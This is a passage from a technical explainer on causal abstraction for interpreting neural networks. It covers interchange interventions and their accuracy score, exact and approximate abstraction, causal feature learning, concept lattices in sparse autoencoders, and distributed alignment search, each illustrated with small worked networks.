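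The network and the algorithm agree on all 256 such swaps (sixteen bases times sixteen sources). After any swap, s counts the unequal pairs among the source's first pair and the base's second pair, and the algorithm also checks whether these two pairs are unequal. The same holds for swaps on {h3, h4}. The network and the algorithm also agree on all 16³ = 4,096 combinations of a base and two sources, where the swap takes cells from both sources.

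The version with three shapes has 81² = 6,561 single-source swaps and 81³ = 531,441 two-source swaps. Geiger and colleagues provide code that confirms the agreement.

The network that finds the larger of two numbers fails such a test because the size of h1 affects its output. With 5 and 3 as the base and 10 and 1 as the source, the first number is larger in both, so the answer should stay at 5 under the algorithm. But copying the source's activation of (9, 0) gives (9 + 0 + 8) / 2 = 8.5.

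Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, describe a swap that copies part of a language model's hidden layer from a source prompt to a base prompt. The base prompt asks what colour coconuts are and offers four colours labelled X, C, P and A, with brown second. The source prompt asks another question, with options labelled K, B, Q and D, and its correct option, D, is fourth. If the copied part stores the position of the correct option, the model should change its answer to the base prompt from C to A, the fourth label. If it answers D instead, the copied part stores the label itself, or something close to it, rather than the position.

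### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks seldom pass every swap, so researchers report the share that they pass. For a set D of base and source pairs, interchange intervention accuracy is

IIA = (1 / |D|) · Σ 1[ N(base; C ← h_C(source)) = A(base; Y ← Y(source)) ],

where |D| is the number of pairs, the sum runs over all of them, and the bracket counts 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 if they differ. Geiger and colleagues define it more generally, as an average in which some swaps can have more weight than others. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a recent study of how a language model adds, uses the plain proportion.

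IIA is 100 percent (256/256) for the cell {h1, h2} but 65.6 percent (168/256) for {h1} alone. The network is the same in both cases and gives the correct output for every ordinary input.

The wrong cell fails because a swap on {h1} leaves h2 at its value from the base. The network then adds the source's h1 to the base's h2, so its count for the first pair mixes two inputs. The table gives the number of swaps that agree with the algorithm for each combination of first pairs. Each entry is out of 16, because the base and the source can each have any of four second pairs.

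| Source's a, b | Base 0, 0 | Base 1, 1 | Base 1, 0 | Base 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

When the source's pair is 0, 1, only h2 encodes its inequality, and we don't copy h2. The network then treats the pair as equal unless the base also has 0, 1. When the source's pair is equal and the base has 0, 1, h2 stays at 1, so the network wrongly treats the pair as unequal. Copying from 1, 0 into 0, 1 gives the activation (1, 1), which no input produces. The network then always answers True, which is correct for half of the second pairs.

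The neuron with zero outgoing weights scores 50 percent here even though it does nothing, so a score of 65.6 percent is weaker evidence of partial success than it may seem. Swapping that neuron never changes the network's answer, which agrees with the algorithm's prediction for the half of the pairs in which Y1 is the same in base and source. Copying the entire hidden layer also scores 50 percent, because the network then gives the source's answer, which matches the prediction only when Y2 is the same in both inputs. Chance agreement is rarer in tasks with many possible answers, such as adding digits.

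The score also depends on which pairs we test. If the source is always the same input as the base, a swap changes nothing, and IIA equals ordinary accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues note. The cell {h1} would score 100 percent on the sixteen pairs of this kind, and on any set of pairs that left out inputs beginning with 0, 1.

The Stanford AI Lab post reports that networks can have perfect ordinary accuracy and imperfect IIA, and takes this as a sign that a network has found a good solution that doesn't systematically follow the algorithm. IIA can also be imperfect because we looked for a variable in the wrong place, as we did with Y1 in our example, where the network follows the algorithm exactly. A low IIA therefore counts against the algorithm only if we have searched well for the right cell. Our four neurons allow fifteen different cells for Y1, and only {h1, h2} passes every swap. A large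 network has too many cells to try them all, and the post suggests using probes to find likely candidates and measuring each component's contribution to the output to rule others out.

Researchers who can train the network themselves can avoid the search. In interchange intervention training, which the post also describes, they choose the cell in advance, perform swaps during training, and count any difference between the resulting output and the algorithm's prediction as an error. The network thus learns to keep the variable in the chosen cell, which gives the cell its intended meaning. This method doesn't help to interpret an existing network.

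### How much of the algorithm the test uses

Muratore and Mathis point out that IIA uses the algorithm only for the answer it gives after an intervention, and argue that researchers therefore don't need to write an algorithm. In their method, a researcher lists the possible answers for each prompt and gives a rule for which answer a swap should produce. For the multiple-choice questions, the list is the four labels in order, and the rule is that the base should take on the source's position. The method then measures how the model divides its probability among the listed answers on the source, and searches for a part of the activation that carries this pattern over to the base.

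A rule can also predict that an answer won't change. If we swap the part of the hidden layer that stores a city's continent, the answer to a question about its continent should change, but the answer to one about its language shouldn't. Without such cases, a swap that replaced everything about the city would also pass the test.

Muratore and Mathis found that, on a benchmark of tasks like these, their method performed about as well as one trained on an algorithm's predictions, given the same amount of data and training. It also works when nobody knows the correct answers, because the targets come from the model, including its mistakes. But the hypothesis only predicts how a variable affects the answer, not how the model gets the variable's value from the input. In our four-bit network, this would mean knowing that a cell can flip the answer without knowing that it compares a with b. The full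 construction includes both, but it requires guessing an algorithm first.

### Exact abstraction

If every intervention that has a counterpart in the algorithm gives a matching result, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network. The formal statement uses two maps. The map τ applies all the value maps at once, so it translates a complete state of the network into a value for every variable in the algorithm. The map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The abstraction is exact if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

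τ(state of the network under i) = state of the algorithm under ω(i).

Schooltink and Zennaro (2024), in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*, express this by requiring that intervening and then abstracting give the same result as abstracting and then intervening. In the swap we worked through, the network's final hidden activation was (0, 1, 1, 0) and its score was 1/2. These translate to Y1 False, Y2 False and the answer True. If we instead translate the intervention, we set Y1 to False in the algorithm on the input 1, 1, 1, 0 and get the same three values.

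The equation covers every variable in the algorithm, whereas IIA compares only the answers. In a network with one hidden layer, this makes little difference, because changing one cell cannot affect another cell in the same layer. In a deeper network, a swap could give the right answer but leave a later cell in a state that stands for the wrong value.

An exact abstraction of a network is useful when it is an algorithm much simpler than the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any network is an exact abstraction of itself, so exactness alone does not make an abstraction useful.

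The definition grew out of work on causal models in general. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) asked when two models with different levels of detail can both describe the same system. They used total cholesterol as an example of a failure. Researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but raising it increased the risk in some experiments and lowered the risk in others. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount, one through LDL and the other through HDL, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect. Rubenstein and colleagues called the relation that rules out such cases an exact transformation. It requires ω to respect the order of interventions, meaning that if one intervention on the detailed model extends another by fixing more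 variables, its translation must extend the other's translation or be the same.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that this definition is too permissive. If the only intervention allowed is to leave the model alone, and only one set of background conditions ever occurs, then any two models can be exact transformations of each other, however unrelated they are, because a map only has to send one model's single outcome to the other's. They therefore required the match to hold under all background conditions, and they derived ω, the translation of interventions, from τ so that it can't be chosen separately to make the models match. Their strictest definition, constructive abstraction, also divides the detailed model's variables into separate groups, one for each variable of the simpler model. These groups are the cells that Geiger and colleagues use.

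The cells give each variable a location, which exactness alone does not. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one holding the final answer of the four-bit task and the other holding Y2. We can work out Y1, since it is True exactly when the answer equals Y2. But to set Y1 to True without changing Y2, we would have to copy Y2 into the answer neuron, so the number we write would depend on the current input. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove the general point with a similar two-bit example. If we mix the coordinates of two cells and translate the interventions to match, the abstraction remains exact, but the variables may no longer have cells of their own. Invertible changes within a cell leave each variable in its own cell.

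Some layers may have no suitable division into cells. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that a slightly weaker kind of abstraction comes with separate groups of variables, apart from minor technical exceptions. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, argue that there are counterexamples, such as a two-dimensional layer in which three concepts each have their own direction. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to one another, so no choice of axes gives every concept a separate coordinate.

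### Approximate abstraction

An exact abstraction fails if a single intervention gives the wrong result. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, argue that nearly all scientific models are approximate, such as the ideal gas law, which is slightly wrong about every real gas. They measure how far a simple model is from exact by its worst error:

d = max over i of distance( τ(state of the detailed model under i), state of the simple model under ω(i) ),

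where the maximum also runs over all background conditions. A distance of 0 means that the abstraction is exact.

Geiger and colleagues let the researcher choose how to compare two states, how likely each intervention is, and which statistic of the errors to report, such as the maximum or the average. IIA is the version that compares only the answers and reports the average. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) therefore describes IIA as a graded measure of faithfulness.

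If we count a wrong answer in the four-bit network as a distance of 1, the worst error is 0 for {h1, h2} and 1 for both {h1} and the neuron that does nothing. The average error separates these last two, because {h1} gives 34.4 percent wrong answers and the neuron that does nothing gives 50 percent. In a large trained network, almost every candidate cell will fail at least one swap, so this worst error can't show which candidate is better.

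Beckers and colleagues also explain why they don't always use the worst case. When we set a room to 70°F, we don't consider heating one corner to an extreme temperature and freezing the rest so that the average comes out right. An abstraction is often useful because it lets us ignore such cases. They therefore also define versions that weight each detailed intervention by how likely someone is to carry it out.

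But an average can hide a pattern in the failures. All 88 failures of {h1} involve a base or a source that begins with 0, 1. If only one input in a hundred began that way, the average over randomly drawn pairs would be about 98 percent or higher, even though the cell would still miss half of the ways a and b can differ.

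## Grouping activation values into classes with one meaning

A cell's activation often contains more detail than the rest of the network uses. In the network for the four-bit task, the cell {h1, h2} stands for the variable Y1, which has only two values, but the cell has three activations: (0, 0) when the first two bits are equal, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the two unequal pairs. The next step adds up the hidden neurons, and h1 + h2 is 1 for both unequal pairs, so nothing after that depends on which of the two bits was the 1.

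Across all sixteen inputs, the network produces nine different hidden activations, three values of the sum s and two answers. Later steps can merge classes but cannot split them, because two inputs with the same hidden activation get the same result from every later calculation.

To decide which activations belong in one value class, we need to know their effects. Two activations z and z′ of a cell C have the same effect if

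N(x; C ← z) = N(x; C ← z′) for every base input x,

where N(x; C ← z) is the network's answer on x while we hold C at z. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) pass this test, because s is the same whichever of them we use. The activations (0, 0) and (1, 0) fail it. On the input 0, 0, 0, 0, the first gives True and the second gives False.

### From a network to an algorithm in three operations

Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment amounts to three operations on the network:

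- Marginalisation drops the neurons in the leftover cell and connects their causes directly to their effects.
- Variable merge turns each remaining cell into a single variable, whose value is the list of its neurons' values.
- Value merge groups those lists into classes.

They illustrate this with the network that finds the larger of two numbers. Dropping h3, which is x1 + x2, changes the formula for the output to (h1 + h2 + x1 + x2) / 2. Merging h1 and h2 gives one variable whose value is a pair, such as (2, 0). Neither operation loses anything that affects the output. The value merge then replaces the pair with G, which is True if h1 is above zero. (The paper prints the condition as h1 ≥ 0, which always holds, because these neurons are never negative.)

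This last step is why the network fails swaps under the algorithm that uses G. After the first two operations, the output depends on the cell only through h1 + h2, which is the absolute difference between the two inputs. By the test above, (2, 0) and (0, 2) belong in the same class, and (2, 0) and (6, 0) belong in different ones, but G separates the first pair and groups the second. For example, if we replace (2, 0) with (0, 2) on the inputs 5 and 3, the output stays at 5, whereas the algorithm with G set to False gives 3. A less obvious variable, D = |x1 − x2|, does fit, and the algorithm that computes the answer as (x1 + x2 + D) / 2 passes every swap.

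Geiger and colleagues warn that merging values can break a model. In their smallest example, X is 0 or 1 and Y is X + 2. If we merge the two values of X, the simplified model no longer determines whether Y is 2 or 3. They leave the exact conditions for a safe merge to future work.

The argument for grouping values by their effects goes back to the philosopher Stephen Yablo. His example is a pigeon that pecks at every shade of red, including crimson and scarlet. "Crimson" is too specific as the cause of the pecking, because the pigeon also pecks at scarlet, and "coloured" is too general, because it would not peck at blue. Yablo says a cause should be proportional to its effect, which means it should include all the differences that matter to the effect and no others. In the four-bit network, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are like crimson and scarlet, and "unequal" is like red.

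### Causal feature learning

Yablo's principle does not include a method for finding the right classes in data. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) introduced one, now known as causal feature learning. It aims to identify which features of an image cause some behaviour in a person, an animal or a neuron exposed to it.

In the main example, two hidden fair coins determine what an image contains. The image has a vertical bar if the first coin, H1, lands on 1, and a horizontal bar if the second coin does. The behaviour T depends on H1 and the horizontal bar, but not on the vertical bar. The vertical bar still predicts T because H1 causes both, much as a barometer predicts the weather without affecting it.

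| Bars in the image | Chance of the behaviour when we only observe | Chance when we make the image ourselves |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 5/6 |
| Horizontal only | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Vertical only | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Neither | 0 | 1/6 |

The two columns differ because drawing a bar by hand does not change the coin. For an image with a horizontal bar, the chance of the behaviour is 1 if H1 is 1 and 2/3 if H1 is 0. When we make the image, both cases are equally likely, so the chance is the average, 5/6. In general,

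- observing: P(T | I = i) = Σ P(T | i, h) · P(h | i)
- making: P(T | man(I = i)) = Σ P(T | i, h) · P(h),

where i is the image, the sums run over the values h of the hidden causes, and "man" stands for manipulation. The observational partition groups images for which the first probability is the same, and the causal partition groups those for which the second is. Here the observational partition has four classes and the causal partition has two, with and without a horizontal bar.

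Each causal class in the example consists of whole observational classes. According to the Causal Coarsening Theorem, this is nearly always true. Among the probability distributions that produce a given observational partition, those whose causal partition splits an observational class have measure zero, so a distribution picked at random has zero probability of being one of them. The theorem assumes that the image comes before the behaviour and that the behaviour does not influence the image. It allows hidden common causes such as H1, but the variables must be discrete. Eberhardt's *Causal Macro Variables* lists the conditions as multinomial distributions, no causal feedback and a technical assumption about the hidden causes.

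The proof starts with two images that affect the behaviour differently. They look the same to an observer only if the influence of the hidden causes exactly cancels this difference. This requirement is a polynomial equation in the probabilities with which the hidden causes produce each image. Some choices of these probabilities violate the equation, so its solutions form a set of measure zero, as a curve does in a plane. There are finitely many pairs of images, so the solutions for all pairs together also have measure zero.

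Chalupka and colleagues constructed an exception in which the behaviour is absent about 23 percent of the time after either of two images when we only observe them. When we make the images, it is absent 23 percent of the time after one and 45 percent after the other.

The theorem reduces the number of experiments needed. A researcher can find the observational classes from existing data, test one image from each, and merge the classes that have the same effect. Chalupka and colleagues did this for the bar example, trained a neural network on the merged labels, and used it to alter images so that the cause switched on or off. Almost 40 percent of the first alterations failed. They then tested the altered images and added the results to the training data, and after twenty rounds of this, about 6 percent failed. So even correct labels for the original images were not enough for the network to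 learn exactly where the classes end.

### How coarse can the classes be?

A second paper, *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016), groups effects as well as causes. It puts two effects in the same class if they are equally likely after every manipulation. It proves that the resulting causal partition is the coarsest description that keeps all the information about what causes what.

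We can sometimes use coarser descriptions if we care about only some of the effects. In the paper's simulation, a horizontal bar makes a group of neurons fire in a single pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar makes them fire in a steady rhythm with probability 0.8. "Horizontal bar" is a proper cause of the pulse, but "vertical bar" is not, because making an image with a vertical bar produces a pulse with probability 0 or 0.8, depending on whether the image also has a horizontal bar. Total cholesterol has the same problem, since it has no single effect on heart disease.

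The causal partition can also be too fine to be useful. If every value has a slightly different effect, every value is a class of its own. Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, note this problem while extending the theorem to continuous outcomes such as income. They divide the outcome into intervals and group two causes if they give the same probability for every interval:

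P(a_k < Y ≤ a_{k+1} | do(x1)) = P(a_k < Y ≤ a_{k+1} | do(x2)) for every k,

where do(x1) means setting the cause to x1. The observational partition uses the same equation without the "do", and the theorem then holds as before. (The paper's introduction states the relation backwards, but its formal theorem has it right.)

Intervals do not guarantee fewer classes, however. Suppose we record only whether the output of the network that computes the larger number is above 10. Differences of 2 and 6 between the inputs still have different effects, because when x1 + x2 is 16, the outputs are 9 and 11 respectively. Huang and colleagues also argue that there are always approximate classes in which any sizeable part has nearly the same average effect as the whole. But the lemma they use requires connections of similar density between any two large groups of points in a graph. Their graph connects causes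 only to effects, so two groups of causes have no connections between them, and their conclusion doesn't follow.

Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, object that the right grain depends on what someone wants to do with the result. They invent a table of how smoking affects the age at which people die:

| | Before 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 89 | 90 or later |
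|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 |
| Other brands | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 |
| No smoking | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 |

Causal feature learning puts Marlboro in a separate class from other brands, because the rows differ in the third decimal place. It also merges dying before 50 with dying after 90, because those columns are identical. For most purposes, we would want to merge the brands and separate the two ages of death.

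Kinney and Watson's alternative assigns a utility to every combination of cause and effect. It merges two effects if they have the same utility whatever the cause. It merges two causes if both have the highest expected utility or if neither does. With their numbers, not smoking has an expected utility of about 1,947, compared with about 1,772 for smoking Marlboro and 1,729 for smoking other brands, so the method merges the two kinds of smoking. This is the intended result, but the method never leaves more than two classes of causes. Because it would group a slightly worse choice with a disastrous one, it explains little about how the system works, though it helps someone pick the best option.

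Eberhardt defends the causal partition as a "privileged level of aggregation" because it keeps all the causal information and nothing else. The two views are partly compatible for neural networks. A researcher's purpose determines which outcome to record, such as the chosen answer or the exact probability of every possible next word. The network's weights then determine which activations have the same effect on that outcome. Recording exact probabilities usually produces far more classes than recording only the answer.

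### Finding the classes inside a network

The Causal Coarsening Theorem is useful mainly when experiments are difficult, as they are with animals or the climate. In a neural network, an experiment only requires running the network again. The input is a common cause of a cell and everything else in its layer, as the hidden coin H1 was in the earlier example, but we know the input and can hold it fixed while we change the cell. We can therefore measure the causal classes directly instead of inferring them from observations.

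We can also compare effects one input at a time, which the four-bit task requires. If all sixteen inputs are equally common, the network answers True half the time for each of the {h1, h2} values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), whether we observe these activations or set them ourselves. Both partitions then put all three activations in one class, so neither distinguishes the values of Y1. Y1's effect depends on whether the second pair is equal, and the two cases cancel out in the average. The test at the start of this section avoids the problem by requiring the same answer on every base input.

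This is also a reason to be cautious about theorems that ignore exceptions of measure zero. Kinney and Watson point out that such a theorem matters only if we accept its way of weighting the possible distributions. Our example task, which makes effects cancel exactly, was not picked at random.

Any activation can be set by hand, but some settings, such as (1, 1) in the cell {h1, h2}, never occur on an ordinary input, so their effects are weak evidence of what the cell normally stands for. A large model also has far too many activations and inputs to compare them all. Researchers therefore look for regularities in how the values of one class are arranged, such as whether they lie close together or along a line.

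### Regions, positions and directions

The function that replaces negative totals with zero is called ReLU. A network of ReLU neurons divides its inputs into regions and computes a linear formula in each. In the network that computes the larger of x1 and x2, the boundary between regions is the line x1 = x2. Where x1 is larger, h2 is zero and the output formula simplifies to x1, and where x2 is larger, h1 is zero and it simplifies to x2.

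These two regions correspond exactly to the two values of G, but G failed as a meaning for the cell {h1, h2}. A correct description of the regions can therefore predict the wrong result for a swap.

In larger networks, the regions are polytopes, flat-sided shapes in many dimensions. Each has a code that records which neurons are on. Two neighbouring regions usually differ only in whether one neuron is on, so their formulas tend to be similar. Under the polytope lens, a meaning belongs to a group of neighbouring regions, and we should expect many boundaries between activations with different meanings.

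The more common view is that a meaning belongs to a direction in a layer, and that the length of the activation along that direction shows how strongly the concept is present. Supporters of the polytope lens object that lengthening an activation can switch later neurons on or off. For example, in the four-bit network, the hidden activation (1, 0, 0, 0) makes s equal to 1, and the answer is False. Doubling it to (2, 0, 0, 0) keeps the direction but makes s equal to 2, and the answer becomes True.

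A related proposal is that a meaning is a place in the space of activations, and that direction matters only locally. Suppose we train a classifier to output a number near 1 for cats and near 0 for dogs. Nothing in this training makes an output of 10 mean "ten times as cat-like". On this view, the layers stretch and fold the space until the activations for cats lie in one place and those for dogs in another.

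Those who assign meanings to directions reply that transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, rescale each activation to a roughly standard length before a layer processes it. The rescaling depends on everything the activation contains, so the exact position of a particular concept would be hard to control. Rescaling may move an activation into another region but keeps its direction, so training should tend to encode concepts as directions. Proponents of this view accept that networks are not linear, and claim only that directions have meanings between the nonlinear steps, which turn old directions into new ones.

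The two views coincide when every boundary passes through the origin, the point where all the numbers are zero, because scaling then never crosses a boundary. For example, the line x1 = x2 passes through the origin, and the point (5, 3) stays on the same side of it when we double both numbers. The four-bit network behaves differently because its boundary at s = 1 does not pass through the origin.

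Experiments on an image classifier and on the language model GPT-2 gave the polytope lens mixed support. Nearby activations usually shared a meaning, and slightly more boundaries separated images of different kinds than images of the same kind. But many directions also had a single meaning. When researchers lengthened an activation, the classifier's answer often changed in places with few boundaries, which the polytope lens had not predicted.

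Directions are also more practical than regions. A researcher can combine "duck" with "sunny day" by adding two directions, but there is no comparable rule for combining two regions. The number of regions can also grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so a list of them would be no easier to understand than the network.

The view that a direction in activation space carries a variable and the view that a region carries it are both guesses about the shape of the value classes. If a direction carries the variable, two activations that differ only in directions perpendicular to it belong in the same class. If a region carries it, each class consists of one or more regions. Finding that activations in the same class have equal effects under intervention can support either guess.

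### Concept lattices in sparse autoencoders

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept simply as a set of inputs. They study sparse autoencoders and call each feature a neuron. A neuron's concept is the set of inputs that activate it. Two operations connect inputs and neurons:

- f(A) = the neurons that are active on every input in A
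- g(M) = the inputs on which every neuron in M is active.

Applying f and then g to a set gives the smallest set containing it that the neurons can pick out together. The sets that this leaves unchanged form a concept lattice, ordered by inclusion.

For the four hidden neurons of the four-bit network, the lattice contains the set of inputs that begin with 1, 0, because exactly those inputs activate h1. It doesn't contain the set of inputs for which Y1 is False. That set includes inputs that begin with 1, 0 and inputs that begin with 0, 1. No neuron is active on all of them, so f gives no neurons and g then gives all sixteen inputs. The lattice can only express conditions in which all the neurons in a group are active, whereas "a and b differ" is true when either h1 or h2 is active. A value map can merge the two cases because it groups activations by what they stand for.

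Zhang and colleagues applied the method to 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, using 168,964 tokens. They chose first letters as the human concepts because these have exact labels and a known hierarchy, in which every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s". For each letter, they found the neurons that were active on at least 70 percent of the letter's tokens and took the one that was active on the fewest tokens overall.

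The sets of tokens looked orderly but seldom had the expected meaning. In 61 percent of cases, a letter's set did not contain all the tokens of any other letter, but this is a weak test because a set can pass it while including most of another letter's tokens. In only 5 percent of cases did the set approximately match the letter itself. The set for "b", for example, also contained "getBean" and "listBox". Zhang and colleagues' best description of such neurons is "the letter near the start", but that isn't quite right either. A rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but on the whole vocabulary its F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly included tokens, was only 0.55.

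The method also failed to recover the hierarchy. Of 58,104 pairs of concepts in which one contained the other, only 0.8 percent kept that order in the autoencoders. In 39 percent, both concepts had the same set, and in 29 percent, neither set contained the other. For example, the prefix "tw" ended up under "w" instead of "t", because the neuron for "w" was also active on tokens with "w" in second place and had the smaller set.

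The lattice sometimes produced new, readable concepts. For example, one neuron was active on forms of "add" and another on verbs for sorting, and the tokens that activated both were forms of "add", "insert" and "delete". A simple rule described 31 percent of such overlaps well. Other overlaps had no recognisable meaning, including one whose neurons were active together eighteen times as often as expected by chance.

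A hierarchy in the lattice is not evidence of a hierarchy in meaning either. In an experiment with artificial clusters of points, none of the labels contained another, but the lattice arranged some clusters under others. Because of where the clusters lay, the sets for inner clusters covered 92 to 95 percent of their outer neighbours, while the sets for outer clusters covered 70 to 73 percent of their inner neighbours. The lattice also groups tokens only by the neurons they activate, so it doesn't show whether the model's later layers treat "getBean" and "bean" alike.

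## Finding the part of a layer that carries a variable

In the network for the four-bit task, two neurons carried Y1 and no other variable. Trained networks seldom separate variables this cleanly. When each neuron mixes several variables, no set of neurons makes a good cell.

### A hidden layer rotated by 20 degrees

The problem already appears in a network with two hidden neurons. This one computes AND, so for two bits a and b it should output 1 when both are 1, and 0 otherwise. Its hidden layer rotates the point (a, b) by 20 degrees, and negative values stay negative:

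- h1 = 0.94a + 0.34b
- h2 = −0.34a + 0.94b
- total = 1.28 · h1 + 0.60 · h2
- output = 1 if the total is 2, otherwise 0

| a, b | h1 | h2 | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | −0.34 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1.28 | 0.60 | 2 | 1 |

The weights 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, rounded. With the exact weights, the total is always a + b.

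The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, V1 = a and V2 = b, and outputs 1 if both are 1. The neuron h1 looks like a good cell for V1. It is at least 0.94 when a is 1 and at most 0.34 when a is 0, so it has a well-defined value map, and a probe could recover the value of a from it without error.

But swapping h1 can give the wrong output. With 0, 1 as the base and 1, 0 as the source, the algorithm takes V1 = 1 from the source, keeps V2 = 1 from the base, and outputs 1. In the network, copying h1 from the source changes the base's activation from (0.34, 0.94) to (0.94, 0.94). The total is then about 1.77, short of the required 2, so the network outputs 0. Because each neuron mixes a and b, the swap removes part of the base's b and leaves part of its a.

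A more lenient output rule wouldn't help, because no cut-off gives the right answer for both of these swaps. Copying h1 from 1, 0 into 1, 1 gives a total of 1.56, and the answer should be 1. Copying it from 1, 1 into 0, 0 gives 1.64, and the answer should be 0. Under the original rule, thirteen of the sixteen possible swaps agree with the algorithm, an IIA of 81 percent, compared with 75 percent for a neuron with no effect.

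The remedy is to undo the rotation before swapping:

- z1 = 0.94 · h1 − 0.34 · h2
- z2 = 0.34 · h1 + 0.94 · h2

Now z1 equals a and z2 equals b. In these coordinates the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), so copying z1 gives (1, 1). Rotating back to the original coordinates gives h1 = 1.28 and h2 = 0.60. The total is 2, and the output is 1. All sixteen swaps now match the algorithm.

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) use a close variant of this network to argue that a swap on neurons may fail simply because we chose the wrong axes. The underlying idea, that networks represent concepts as patterns across many neurons, dates from work by Paul Smolensky and others in the 1980s.

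### Distributed alignment search

We knew the angle in this example because we had built the network. In a trained network, someone has to find the rotation, and Geiger and colleagues' method for this is distributed alignment search, or DAS. It starts from a hypothesised algorithm and a choice of layer. In a language model, the researcher also chooses a token, because each layer computes a separate activation for every token in the text. The steps are:

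1. Choose k, the number of coordinates in the variable's cell.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation R.
3. Sample a base and a source input, and work out the algorithm's answer on the base when the variable has its value from the source.
4. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer, and rotate both activations with R.
5. Copy the cell's k coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and run the rest of the network.
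6. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's, and adjust R slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This is gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for many pairs, then measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the search.

The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. In symbols, steps 4 and 5 replace the base's activation with

h′ = Rᵀ( m ∘ R h(source) + (1 − m) ∘ R h(base) ),

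where the mask m is 1 for the coordinates in the cell and 0 for the others, ∘ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and Rᵀ undoes R. The search minimises the loss

L(R) = − Σ log P( A(base; Y ← Y(source)) | base, h ← h′ ),

where the sum runs over the sampled pairs and P is the probability that the network gives to the algorithm's answer after the swap. A pair adds about 0.1 to the loss if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. IIA could not guide the search directly, because a tiny rotation usually leaves the number of correct answers unchanged.

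R must be an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect the layer's coordinates but cannot stretch them. Since a swap copies all k coordinates in a cell together, rotating the axes within the cell doesn't change the result. DAS therefore finds a k-dimensional subspace, and the individual axes inside it need not mean anything. For an algorithm with two variables, DAS uses two cells and can copy each from a different source in the same swap.

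Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on networks they had trained on the hierarchical equality task, with random vectors as objects. The networks had three hidden layers and performed the task perfectly. The table shows the IIA (in percent) for the algorithm that computes both equalities, in a network with sixteen neurons per layer.

| Cell for each variable | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
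| 1 rotated coordinate | 88 | 51 | 50 |
| 2 rotated coordinates | 97 | 54 | 50 |
| 8 rotated coordinates | 100 | 57 | 50 |
| Neurons closest to the learned axes | 73 | 56 | 48 |
| Best block of adjacent neurons | 60 | 56 | 52 |

In the first layer, a single rotated coordinate per equality does much better than any of the tested sets of neurons. The scores are from the best of three runs on the training pairs, which biases them slightly upward, but R has only 256 entries, too few to memorise 640,000 pairs. The scores fall to chance by the third layer, which suggests that the network has combined the two equalities by then. However, the drop disappears under the non-linear changes of coordinates in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

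The search took about eight minutes. Trying every set of 16 neurons in a layer of 32 would have taken about 19 years, so the comparison in the last row covers only adjacent neurons.

A cell can score perfectly on swaps for "a equals b" even if it stores the objects a and b themselves, because copying the two objects also copies their relation. Geiger and colleagues tested for this by learning a second rotation inside the cell and looking there for the identity of the first object. They found nothing above chance (about 51 percent), so the cell seems to store only the equality.

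The same check had the opposite result in BERT. They trained this model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". A cell of 256 coordinates out of 768 gave an IIA of 100 percent for the variable "the first word implies the second". But half of that cell gave 98 percent for the identity of a word. What had looked like a relation was a pair of stored words. (The paper also reports that DAS beat blocks of neurons here, but its nine scores for those blocks are identical to the nine for the equality task, so one set is probably a copying mistake.)

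DAS can also raise IIA in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing and answer at chance. It did so when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the sixteen input numbers, but not when the layer was small. Geiger and colleagues take these results as evidence that DAS cannot construct new behaviour from random structure, but the results support that claim only for the smaller layers.

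### Learning the size of the cell

With DAS, the researcher has to choose the size k. In a layer with 1,024 coordinates, finding the best value could mean running the search 1,024 times. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k together with the rotation.

It does this by making the edges of the cell soft. The cell for a variable runs from a boundary b₁ to a boundary b₂, and coordinate number i has the weight

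m_i = sigmoid( (i − b₁) / β ) · sigmoid( (b₂ − i) / β ),

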